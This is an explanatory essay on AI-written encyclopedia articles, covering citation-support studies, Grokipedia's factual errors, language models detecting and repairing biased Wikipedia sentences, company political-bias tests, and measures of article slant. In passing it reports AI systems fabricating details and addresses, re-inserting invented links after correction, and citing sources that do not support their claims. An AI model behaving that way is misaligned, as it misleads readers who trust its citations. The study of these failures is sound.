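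A claim can be false even when its cited source supports it. In *Grokipedia*, his first look at the site, Sanger traced several of its early errors to bad sources. A support check tests only whether the source backs the sentence, so it doesn't catch such errors, and only better sources would prevent them.

When a claim fails the check, the program can find another source, rewrite the sentence to match the source it has, or delete the sentence. Finding another source is the riskiest option, because the program then looks for any page that agrees with a conclusion already written. Weak models also handle corrections badly. In a preliminary test by Rao and colleagues, a small model used the link checker and then put back addresses the tool had flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained.

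When Pangram flags a participant's text, Wiki Education's staff remove it from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source paragraph behind each claim (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). The text can return only if the participant does so. A pipeline could require its drafting model to quote its sources in the same way and store each quotation beside the sentence, so that the judge compares two short passages instead of searching a long document.

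### Measured support rates

STORM set the pattern for machine-written encyclopedia articles in 2024. It collected perspectives from Wikipedia articles on related topics, then simulated conversations in which writers with those perspectives questioned an expert who answered from web sources. It turned the conversations into an outline and wrote the article section by section, with citations. A small language model used to check the citations classified 85% of the sentences as supported by the cited passages. Most of the failures were improper inferences and inaccurate paraphrases rather than invented claims.

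WikiCrow, from the same year, wrote Wikipedia-style articles about human genes from scientific papers. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the WikiCrow work among studies that compared machine and human articles and reached different conclusions. Neither program changed Wikipedia much. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of such systems, found that their developers generally did not involve Wikipedia's community in evaluating them or get the results into the site.

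Commercial research agents came next, and researchers have since tested their citations on a larger scale. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an encyclopedia. It took 100 new articles that had passed Wikipedia's "good article" review, asked research agents to write on the same subjects without reading Wikipedia, and checked each cited statement against the web page it cited. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions, and Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source agents.

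| Study | Text checked | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | STORM's articles | 85% |
| Venkit and colleagues, 2025 | Answers from AI search engines and research agents | 40–80% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Wikipedia-style articles by nine agents | 7–68% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | Reports by 11 leading commercial models | 39–77% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | Reports by three open models | 24–51% |
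| Hirsch and colleagues, 2026 | Reports by three open-source agents | 7%, 29% and 59% |

The studies in the table used different methods, so their scores do not show a decline since 2024. STORM's judge compared sentences with passages that the program had collected itself, while the Wang and Onweller teams fetched the cited pages again, which is harder. Wang and colleagues' lowest score came from an agent that cited very little, and they warn that paywalls and unclear citation habits lower the scores. They also did not run the check on the human-written articles, so these numbers don't show how far the machines are behind. The leading companies have since replaced the models in these tests, and current ones may do better.

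Still, even the best commercial model in Onweller and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5, left almost a quarter of its cited claims unsupported. Its links worked 99% of the time and led to a page on the right topic 96% of the time, so a reader who only glanced at the linked page would not notice the problem.

In Wang and colleagues' test, only 3% to 7% of statements contradicted the page they cited, so most of the unsupported statements made claims that the page didn't contain. Many of those claims may be true. In AI-Q, the best of Hirsch and colleagues' three agents, invented content made up about 31% of the errors in the final reports. Most of the other errors were citations that the system had dropped or left incomplete while passing information between sub-programs.

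The same study suggests ways to draft more accurately. Sub-programs that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while one in AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's final writer the original snippets instead of the sub-programs' notes, which raised its support rate from about 65% to 70%. A one-line instruction not to use uncited information worked equally well.

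Letting a model do more research can also make its citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. An operator who wants verifiable articles should probably have the model write each sentence with one document open, as a careful human editor does, rather than from many search results at once.

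### Small error rates in long articles

Suppose a pipeline does far better than any of these systems and only 1% of its claims are unsupported. If the failures are independent, an article with 200 claims has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no unsupported claims. The average article has two. For half of such articles to have none, the rate would have to fall to about 0.35%. For 95% to have none, it would have to fall to about one claim in 3,900.

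Real failures cluster within articles rather than occurring independently. In Wiki Education's worst articles, nearly every claim failed. At the same average failure rate, clustering leaves more articles with no failures, so 13% is probably too pessimistic. It also means that spot-checking ten claims per article would quickly expose the worst cases.

An imperfect checker helps. If it catches three-quarters of the unsupported claims, 0.25% of claims are still unsupported and about 61% of articles contain no unsupported claims. But if it also wrongly rejects 5% of the supported claims, each article loses about ten of them.

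### Bill Adair's two biographies

Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked Grokipedia's entry about himself in November 2026. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), he counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry, "Bill Adair (journalist)", which is labeled as fact-checked by Grok. In seven of them, Grok seemed to have made up a detail, such as an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's article on Adair is about 700 words long and has no errors. At Grokipedia's rate, an article of that length would have about four.

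A second Grokipedia entry merges Adair with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002, so one man manages the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later wins a Pulitzer Prize. A claim-by-claim check could miss this, because each sentence may accurately report a real source about one of the two Bill Adairs. The checker has to confirm both that the source contains the claim and that it is about the same person as the article.

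Adair nevertheless thinks that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because it is good at finding and summarising obscure facts from the internet. The New York Times reporter Charlie Savage had a similar experience with his own entry. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations*, Savage (2026) complains that the entry was full of disinformation, but says that its basic biography was accurate, and so were minor details from other websites that Wikipedia lacked, such as the level of honours on his degree.

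Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that it took evidence and persistence to get a false story about selective quotation removed. Grok agreed to delete it after a request that focused on that passage alone. The evidence included a Justice Department press release showing that the plea agreement in the story came too late for the story to be true. Grok also accepted Savage's own blog post as reliable evidence. It was right to do so in this case, but people could also try to use their own blog posts to get true statements they dislike deleted.

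### An article that passes every check

Wikipedia's article on Adair has no errors, but Adair says it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of Adair's work. A citation checker would pass the article because it tests only the sentences that are there. A hostile biography of a politician could pass too, with a hundred accurate, well-cited reports of scandals and nothing about the laws the politician enacted.

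In Wang and colleagues' test, the best agent covered only 31% of the facts in the corresponding Wikipedia articles. On an article about parasitic ants, all the agents gave the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts. Omissions like these are mostly harmless, but on contested subjects they can favour one side. Venkit and colleagues found that research agents could give thoroughly cited but highly one-sided answers to debate questions.

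The check can itself add slant. If one side of a dispute publishes in paywalled journals and the other on free websites, a pipeline that deletes whatever it cannot verify will remove parts of the first side's case and leave the second's intact, even though every remaining sentence has a source that supports it.

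## Neutral wording and fair proportion between views

The neutrality rule also covers an article's wording and the space it gives each view, which citation checks don't assess. Wording is the easier of the two to check, for both language models and human readers.

### Three ways to give a model the policy

The simplest way to apply the neutrality policy is to paste it, or a summary of it, into the model's prompt. But Wikipedia's policy runs to about 15,000 words, and most of it is irrelevant to any given sentence. An operator can instead split the policy into pieces and have a program retrieve only the relevant ones.

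Training changes the model itself, so that it tends towards neutral wording without being told. Training can start from written principles, as in constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described in 2022. In this method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Anthropic has since moved away from short lists. In January 2026 it announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil good judgment, according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon.

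Developers can also train models on Wikipedia's many examples of good editing, since editors usually give a reason when they fix a biased sentence. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 and kept those that editors had justified on neutrality grounds. They paired each biased sentence with its replacement to create the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. In one example, a headline has John McCain "exposed" as unprincipled. Changing the verb to "described" reports the opinion without implying that it is true. A model trained on the pairs reproduced the editor's rewrite 46% of the time. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025), in *WETBench*, later added pairs in Portuguese and Vietnamese, and whole paragraphs in English.

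### Editing one sentence

A Wikipedia article about a clinic listed its services, including acupuncture and Chinese herbal medicine, and added that the clinic "can treat many types of health conditions". *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows what a Wikipedia editor and a language model each did with the sentence.

A careful editor first separates the sentence's two claims. One, that the clinic offers acupuncture, is a plain fact its price list would confirm. The other, that it can treat many conditions, is a medical claim that the sentence states as fact. Wikipedia's policy is not to state seriously contested assertions as facts, so the edit should attribute the medical claim to the clinic, which "says it treats many types of health conditions", and change nothing else. Someone then has to check the source again. If it is the clinic's own website, it supports the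 new wording better than the old. If it is a newspaper report that never quotes the clinic, it does not support the attribution.

The Wikipedia editor changed "can treat" to "treats", which if anything makes the claim stronger. When asked for a neutral version, GPT-4 wrote that the clinic "provides services" for these conditions. When asked to criticise the sentence before revising it, it wrote "claims to treat". Both are arguably better than the editor's version, though "claims" suggests that the clinic is wrong, and the model's instructions warned against wording that implies how believable a statement is. All three versions leave open whether the article should mention medical research on herbal medicine.

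### Detecting biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether language models could detect biased sentences and correct them. For the detection task, they asked three models to label sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as biased or neutral. Half were sentences that an editor had flagged, and half were the editors' rewrites. The models received either a bare request, Wikipedia's neutrality rules in five lines, or rules tailored to biased language, each with or without ten labelled examples. The 18 combinations of model and prompt produced 5,358 usable answers.

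The models averaged 58% accuracy at telling biased sentences from neutral ones, when guessing would give 50%. The best result in the study was 64%, from GPT-4 with 20 examples and model-written explanations of each. Adding Wikipedia's rules to the prompt made no significant difference. The models erred in opposite directions on the same sentences and prompts. GPT-3.5 labeled about two-thirds of the neutral sentences biased, and Mistral-Medium about a third. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore change the encyclopedia's standard of neutrality without changing its rules.

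The models detected bias best when a sentence contained an obviously subjective word, but relying on such words also misled them. GPT-4 marked one sentence as biased for "calling Obama a 'hypocrite'", although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called him one. The models missed most biased sentences that had no loaded adjective.

The 64% is weaker evidence against machines than it looks. Each label records one editor's decision, made with the whole article in view, while the models saw a single sentence. For example, an editor objected to a sentence about people seeing far across Lake Michigan on a clear day, and it is hard to guess why from the sentence alone. The "neutral" labels are flawed too. The corpus counts "treats many types of health conditions" as neutral, so a model that flagged it would be marked wrong. People also find the task hard. In an older experiment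 that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in an edit only 37% of the time.

The models are also old. Ashkinaze and colleagues published *Seeing Like an AI* in May 2026, but they had posted a preprint in July 2024, and its newest model was a GPT-4 version from January 2024. Current models are far stronger and would probably score higher, but they could hardly get near 100% on labels like these.

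### Repairing them

Repairing sentences went better. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 sentences that editors had flagged, under four sets of instructions, and compared the 800 rewrites with the editors' own. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones an editor had also removed. It changed about 14 words per sentence on average, compared with four for the editors, and it added more words than it removed, while the editors mostly deleted.

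| Instructions to GPT-4 | Editors' removed words that it also removed | Its removed words that editors also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite, changing as little as possible | 67% | 47% |
| Criticise, then rewrite | 89% | 29% |
| Criticise, then rewrite, changing as little as possible | 82% | 36% |

When GPT-4 criticised a sentence before editing it, its edits were more thorough but less restrained. The lack of restraint is a problem for a machine-written encyclopedia because each extra change can make a sentence less faithful to its cited source. One sentence began with "Unfortunately" and reported that residents of Java rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The editor changed only that word. After criticising the sentence, GPT-4 wrote that the language was "less commonly" used, "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences",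 which is vaguer about how little people use it and why.

Two of the researchers checked 48 of the rewrites for invented facts and found none. The most common needless addition was a hedge or an unnecessary second side. When rewriting a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature, the model added that support can vary and that readers should check the documentation. A single hedge is harmless, but a pipeline that adds one to every firm statement will make settled matters look disputed, which also breaks the neutrality rule.

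Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited 147 Americans online, trained them briefly on neutral language, and showed each of them ten biased sentences. Each sentence came with two unlabeled rewrites in random order, one by an editor and one by GPT-4. Participants chose the GPT-4 version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot that allowed ties, participants rated the two versions as comparable in 21% of cases and still chose GPT-4's more often in the rest.

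The participants were not Wikipedia editors, and GPT-4 had also tidied grammar and style, which may have swayed them. Readers can easily mistake polish for neutrality when they see only one sentence. A company that tuned its encyclopedia to reader ratings could produce prose that sounds impartial to the public but that experienced editors would still want to change.

Ashkinaze and colleagues propose that models monitor Wikipedia's talk pages for complaints about neutrality and then offer rewrites, so that people find the problems and models fix them. A pipeline without such complaints has to find the problems itself, which the models did badly in the study.

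### Newer results on repair

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, May 2026) tested the retrieval method on harder material. The test used 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors argue about neutrality, each with an editor's explanation of what was wrong. A language model judged whether a rewrite fixed the problem.

Search programs usually retrieve the passages closest in meaning to the input, which often turns up the wrong rules. For a sentence that describes Hamas as a "militant organization", a similarity search returns advice on describing political movements. The rule that applies is a general one against stating a disputed characterisation in Wikipedia's voice, and it shares almost no vocabulary with the sentence. Sun and colleagues therefore had a model split the policy into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. For every sentence, a model checked each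 rule's condition, and the rewriting model received only the actions of the rules that applied.

| What the rewriting model (DeepSeek-V4) received | Sentences fixed |
|---|---|
| No policy | 32.7% |
| 5 to 20 policy passages, chosen by similarity | 55.1–60.8% |
| All the rules | 63.5% |
| Only the rules that applied | 68.2% |

Most of the gain comes from having the policy at all. Using only the rules that applied, instead of all of them, added a gain of five sentences out of 107, which could easily shrink in a rerun. Two human raters who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order as the judge. The rewrites also lost some content. On a five-point scale for keeping the original facts, DeepSeek-V4's rewrites fell from 4.70 with no policy to 4.13 with the selected rules.

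This seems to conflict with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that policy text hardly helped, but the two studies measured different tasks. Rules may help little when a model has to predict which sentences an editor disliked, but a lot when it is told that a sentence is faulty and needs guidance on what kind of repair to make. Part of the gain may also come from prompting the model to change anything at all. Without the policy, a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fixed 6.5% of the sentences and scored almost perfectly for preserving content, so it had probably left most of them nearly unchanged.

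Examples seem to teach models to edit with restraint. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model GPT-4o mini with a bare request, with the policy and instructions, and with the policy and a few examples of editors' fixes. Five examples worked best. They raised the English rewrites' overlap with the editor's wording from 0.34 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from a classifier trained to recognise neutral sentences barely differed, at 0.90 for the bare request and 0.91 for five examples. The examples had mostly taught the model to make few changes, as Wikipedia's editors do, which is useful to an operator who wants citations to survive the neutralising step.

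### How AI companies test for even-handedness

The companies that make the models have their own reasons to care about neutrality. Anthropic published its method in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published its own a month earlier.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased five ways, from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.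 Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies is probably higher. Politics, public policy and social issues come up in about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If ChatGPT's share is similar, 0.01% of all replies would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low.

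Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without the standing instructions that their companies' own products use, so the conditions were not identical.

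Anthropic had used its own model to grade its rivals, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Models that agree may still make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

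Scores have since risen towards the top of the scale. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96% in April 2026. In October it gave its 5.5 models 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), a piece on a machine-run news site. The site tested two of those models on 36 mirror-image prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. At 99%, the test can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

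Neutrality can also be judged by users' perceptions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the instructions makes many models' answers more neutral and more widely trusted. Perception is a sensible measure for a company that wants customers of every party, but Wikipedia's policy rules it out as a standard for articles because public opinion does not count towards a view's weight.

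None of these tests covers the choice of sources, so a model can treat both parties alike in conversation and still write from a lopsided set of sources. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. Anthropic's test requests include persuasive essays, stories and jokes, but nothing like an encyclopedia article written from a given set of sources. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test within weeks of Grokipedia's launch, yet Grokipedia cites Stormfront and InfoWars.

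Even-handedness is also a different standard from due weight. Anthropic's test rewards equal depth for opposing positions, which suits a chatbot asked to argue each side, but an encyclopedia that gave equal depth to a round Earth and a flat one would violate due weight. Both companies allow for this. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Someone must still decide which disputes qualify, and Wikipedia does this by weighing sources.

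### Calculating a view's weight

Wikipedia has no formula for due weight, but a program needs one. A simple version defines a view's weight as its share of quality-weighted sources:

weight of view A = (total quality scores of the sources that back A) ÷ (total quality scores of the sources that back any view)

Suppose a pipeline finds 20 sources on a disputed question and scores them all equally. Fourteen back view A and six back view B, so A's weight is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. If the operator then filters by source tier and four of B's sources are dropped, A's weight rises to 14 ÷ 16, or 87.5%. In a 1,000-word discussion divided by weight, B's space falls from 300 words to 125, even though nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared.

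If the four sources the filter removed were content farms, 87.5% is the better figure. But other choices also change the result, as some variations on the same 20 sources show.

| How the pipeline counts | Score for A | Score for B | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every source counts as one | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Four weak sources for B count as nothing | 14 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Those four count as half a source each | 14 | 4 | 78% |
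| Twelve of A's sources reprint one news agency report, and count as one | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| One of B's sources is a major review article, and counts as ten | 14 | 15 | 48% |

Each row uses a defensible rule. Twelve newspapers that print the same agency story are not twelve independent sources. A review that summarises hundreds of studies should count for more than one newspaper article, although a weight of ten is arbitrary. Depending on the rule, A is either the overwhelming view or the minority one.

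The search step influences which sources the program counts. A search in English misses most of what Polish historians have written about a Polish subject. A search for view A under the name its supporters use will mostly find sources that support it. The program also has to decide which view each source supports, and it can easily misclassify a book that describes A for thirty pages in order to refute it as supporting A.

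Turning a view's weight into text takes another decision. A strictly proportional article would give a view with 2% of the sources 20 words in every 1,000, while Wikipedia's policy would often leave it out altogether. Placement also matters, since a view in the opening paragraph gets more attention than one near the end. A program could give a minority view its proportional share of words but put it where readers are likely to miss it.

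Better sentence-level training cannot fix this problem of proportion. A model that had learned every pair in the Wiki Neutrality Corpus perfectly would describe A and B in neutral wording and attribute every contested claim, but it would still give B 300 words or 125 depending on the filter. The corpus contains nothing that could teach it how much space each view should get. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose the corpus partly because spotting biased language takes no outside information, and they left proportion out of their study. Sun and colleagues kept only disputes where the fault lay in a single sentence. One of the five rules in Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompt was to indicate the relative prominence of opposing views, but a model can only guess at this from one sentence.

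Bigger models still have this problem, though it may be harder to see. A model trained on a lot of text has learned much about which views are mainstream, and its own judgment of proportion may often be better than a count of 20 search results. But that judgment also depends on a pool of sources, the model's training data, and nobody outside the company can inspect it or argue about what is missing from it.

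### The objection that neutrality is impossible

Many critics would say that these difficulties are unavoidable, because every description involves choosing words, facts and authorities, each choice reflects somebody's values, and no neutral standpoint exists. On this view, a rule that defers to "reliable sources" favours whoever already runs the universities and newspapers, and calling the result neutral makes the favouritism harder to see. The companies partly concede this. Anthropic writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero on OpenAI's own bias scale.

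The objection is right that perfect neutrality is impossible, as the due-weight table shows, since every row involves judgment. But some texts are still less biased than others. "Described" is a more neutral verb than "exposed", and people who despise McCain can see that as well as people who admire him. An article that cites 14 historians and two content farms is less open to objection than one that cites two historians and 14 content farms. An editor or operator needs only comparisons like these to improve a text.

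Once neutrality is treated as a matter of degree, the operator can state which approximation it is aiming for and test whether it succeeds. It can ask whether each side would recognise its own position in the article. Anthropic trains Claude towards a version of this test, the "Ideological Turing Test", which is close to the one Wales set in 2001. The operator can also swap the parties in a request and compare the answers. For due weight, a pipeline can compute A's share under several reasonable source pools. If A stays above 65% in all of them, the article can safely call it the majority view. If A ranges from 33% to 87.5%, as in the table, a person should choose the figure instead of the program. Where a survey of specialists exists, the operator can compare the article's proportions with the survey's.

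Every such test relies on a definition that someone could dispute, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own. Requiring words like "although" to appear at the same point in both answers would have failed almost every model, while comparing only length would have missed slanted wording. A score of 99% therefore applies only to the definition the test uses.

The values that critics complain about remain, but people can find them in the list of sources, the quality scores, and the rule for reprints. On Wikipedia, an editor who thinks a good source is missing can propose it on the talk page. A pipeline's operator can offer the same opportunity only by publishing the source pool and scores behind each article, because readers cannot tell from well-attributed prose alone that four sources for B were dropped.

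## Why Wikipedia's political articles became less slanted

Wikipedia publishes articles before correcting them, so it can tolerate a slanted new article only if later editors fix it. Business-school researchers Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, later joined by Yuan Gu, tested whether editors do this in articles about American politics. They found that the articles became less slanted over Wikipedia's first decade, but most of the change did not come from editors revising old text.

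### How to score an article's slant

Slant measures which party a text leans towards and how far, on a scale with zero in the middle. Bias is the absolute value of slant, so an article at −0.2 and one at +0.2 both have a bias of 0.2.

The method was designed for newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, wanted to compare more than 400 American dailies without having people read them. They started from the speeches of members of Congress, whose politics are known. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats, talking about the same tax, said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that prefers "death tax" therefore sounds more like a Republican. The method turns this idea into a number in four steps:

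1. Count every two-word and three-word phrase in the 2005 Congressional Record by speaker, after dropping words such as "the" and cutting the rest down to their roots.
2. Discard phrases that newspapers hardly ever use or use all the time. From the rest, keep the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases that the two parties used most unequally, as measured by a chi-squared test.
3. Fit a straight line for each phrase *p*, relating how much members used it to how Republican their voters were (George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state). The line has an intercept *a*ₚ and a slope *b*ₚ. A positive slope means that members from more Republican places used the phrase more.
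4. Measure each phrase's share of all the uses of the 1,000 phrases in the newspaper, *f*ₚ, and combine the shares:

score = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) ÷ Σ *b*ₚ²

The score estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. A phrase with a slope of zero does not affect the score.

Greenstein and Zhu made two small changes to the scoring for Wikipedia. They subtracted 0.49, the score of a text with none of the 1,000 phrases, from every score, so that such texts score zero, negative scores mean a Democratic slant, and positive scores mean a Republican slant. They also capped the values of the nine most extreme phrases on each side at the value of the tenth, because a single extreme phrase can dominate a short article's score.

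For a worked example, suppose the list had only two phrases. "Death tax" has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and "estate tax" has an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1. So a member whose district gave Bush 70% of its vote says "death tax" 70% of the time. An article that uses "death tax" once and "estate tax" three times has shares of 0.25 and 0.75, and its score is

[1 × (0.25 − 0) + (−1) × (0.75 − 1)] ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.25

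A text with neither phrase scores 0.5 on this short list, so the article's slant is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, which leans Democratic.

| Phrases in the article | Slant | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| One "death tax", three "estate tax" | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two of each | 0 | 0 |
| One "estate tax" | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show the method's main weakness on Wikipedia. An article with one party phrase gets the most extreme score available, and an article with none looks neutral. Of the 28,382 Wikipedia articles that Greenstein and Zhu could score, 41% contained exactly one phrase. The average newspaper used the 1,000 phrases over 13,000 times in 2005, so unusual uses tended to cancel out. The score also ignores context, so an article that explains why opponents call the estate tax a "death tax" gets a more Republican score.

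Even for members of Congress, the scores correlated with actual ideology at only 0.61. Gentzkow and Shapiro inferred from this that about 63% of the variation in newspapers' scores is probably noise. Averaging over thousands of articles reduces noise, so the studies below measure Wikipedia as a whole much more reliably than any single page.

Some phrases measure an article's subject more than its wording. "Rosa Parks" counts as Democratic and "Saddam Hussein" as Republican. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to leave out one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its frequent use of "African American" put its score more than 13 standard deviations from the average. The zero point marks only the middle of the two parties' language in 2005. If one party is wrong about something, an accurate article may well lean towards the other, and the due weight rule would allow this. The phrase list covers only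 American politics, in English, and predates terms such as "Obamacare".

### New articles leaned the other way

In January 2011 Greenstein and Zhu collected every article in English Wikipedia that mentioned "Republican" or "Democrat", then removed those about countries other than the United States. About 40% of the remaining 70,668 articles contained at least one of the phrases. They also scored up to ten earlier versions of each article, spread across its history.

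| Year | Average slant | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −0.53 | 0.55 |
| 2003 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| 2010 | −0.07 | 0.21 |

The 2002 figures come from few articles, and the drop from 2002 to 2003 is probably exaggerated. But the decline continued in later years, when the samples were large.

*Is Wikipedia Biased?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) attributes the decline in average slant mainly to newer articles, which leaned the opposite way from older ones and far outnumbered them. Revision contributed less, since most articles arrived with a slant and changed only mildly afterwards. The paper concludes that there is only "a weak tendency for articles to become less biased over time", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased* (2012).

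*Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, a companion paper by Greenstein and Zhu (2012), gives fuller statistics. Of the articles with more than one version, 68% had exactly the same slant in the first and last versions, but that figure is inflated because an article with no party phrases in either version counts as unchanged. A fairer group is the 12,902 articles with a measurable slant in both versions. Only 9% of them switched sides, and only four articles moved by more than 1.0.

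The same pattern appears in the table, where average slant shrank by about 60% between 2003 and 2010 but average bias shrank by only 30%. Left-leaning and right-leaning articles increasingly cancelled each other out. If the articles themselves had been moving to the middle, the two measures would have fallen more or less together. In the sample as a whole, articles on civil rights leaned Democratic (−0.16) and those on trade leaned Republican (0.06). This cancelling is little help to a reader who looks up one article. Greenstein told Kellogg Insight, in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), that a single article wouldn't necessarily give a complete view of a topic, and that nobody knew how often articles with different slants link to one another.

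Nobody is sure why the early articles leaned so far left. Greenstein suggested to Kellogg Insight that the first contributors included disproportionately many college students, who had fast campus connections, or that a group of opinionated Democrats happened to arrive early. Among articles created after 2005, the difference in slant between older and newer ones mostly disappeared.

Revision could not have reduced the slant of most articles by much, because most were rarely revised. Half of all revisions went to 3.3% of the articles, and 90% went to 28% of them. When Greenstein and Zhu weighted articles by how much editing they received, the average slant was only −0.15 in 2002 and soon settled at around −0.05. Heavily edited articles were therefore less slanted throughout, though the data can't establish whether the editing caused this.

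### Length, revision and Britannica

An article on abortion may use more partisan language than one on a dam just because of its subject. To control for this, Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which experts write and professional editors revise. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on the same American political subjects in June 2012, checked the matches by hand, and scored both versions.

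Wikipedia's articles were slightly more Democratic and more biased than Britannica's. Length explained much of the difference, as Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778. In the regressions, doubling an article's length was associated with about 0.02 more bias. Per word, Wikipedia's articles were slightly less biased than Britannica's.

Articles with more revisions or contributors were only slightly less biased, by 0.01 for each doubling of either. The gap with Britannica disappeared only in heavily revised articles, and the average of 1,924 revisions per article was not enough to close it. Matching Britannica would still leave some bias on average, since Britannica's articles leaned Democratic too. The average bias of Wikipedia's political articles in 2010 was 0.21. At 0.01 per doubling, removing it would take 21 doublings, or about two million times as many revisions.

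The two coefficients imply that length is expensive. If an article becomes *L* times as long and receives *R* times as many revisions, the expected change in its bias is

0.02 × log₂ *L* − 0.01 × log₂ *R*

This is zero when *R* = *L*². Two doublings of length add 0.04 and four doublings of revisions offset that, so an article four times as long needs sixteen times as many revisions. Wikipedia's articles in the sample were 2.3 times as long as Britannica's, so by this rule they needed a little over five times as many revisions to offset the extra length. Grokipedia's median entry without a Wikipedia notice is 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's article, so it would need about 21 times as many.

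The sixteenfold figure is rough. Greenstein and Zhu give both coefficients to two decimal places, and because of rounding alone the true figure could be anywhere from four to about a thousand times as many revisions. The coefficients are also correlations from one encyclopedia at one date, so they cannot show that adding revisions to an article would make it less biased. Editors may revise some kinds of article more than others.

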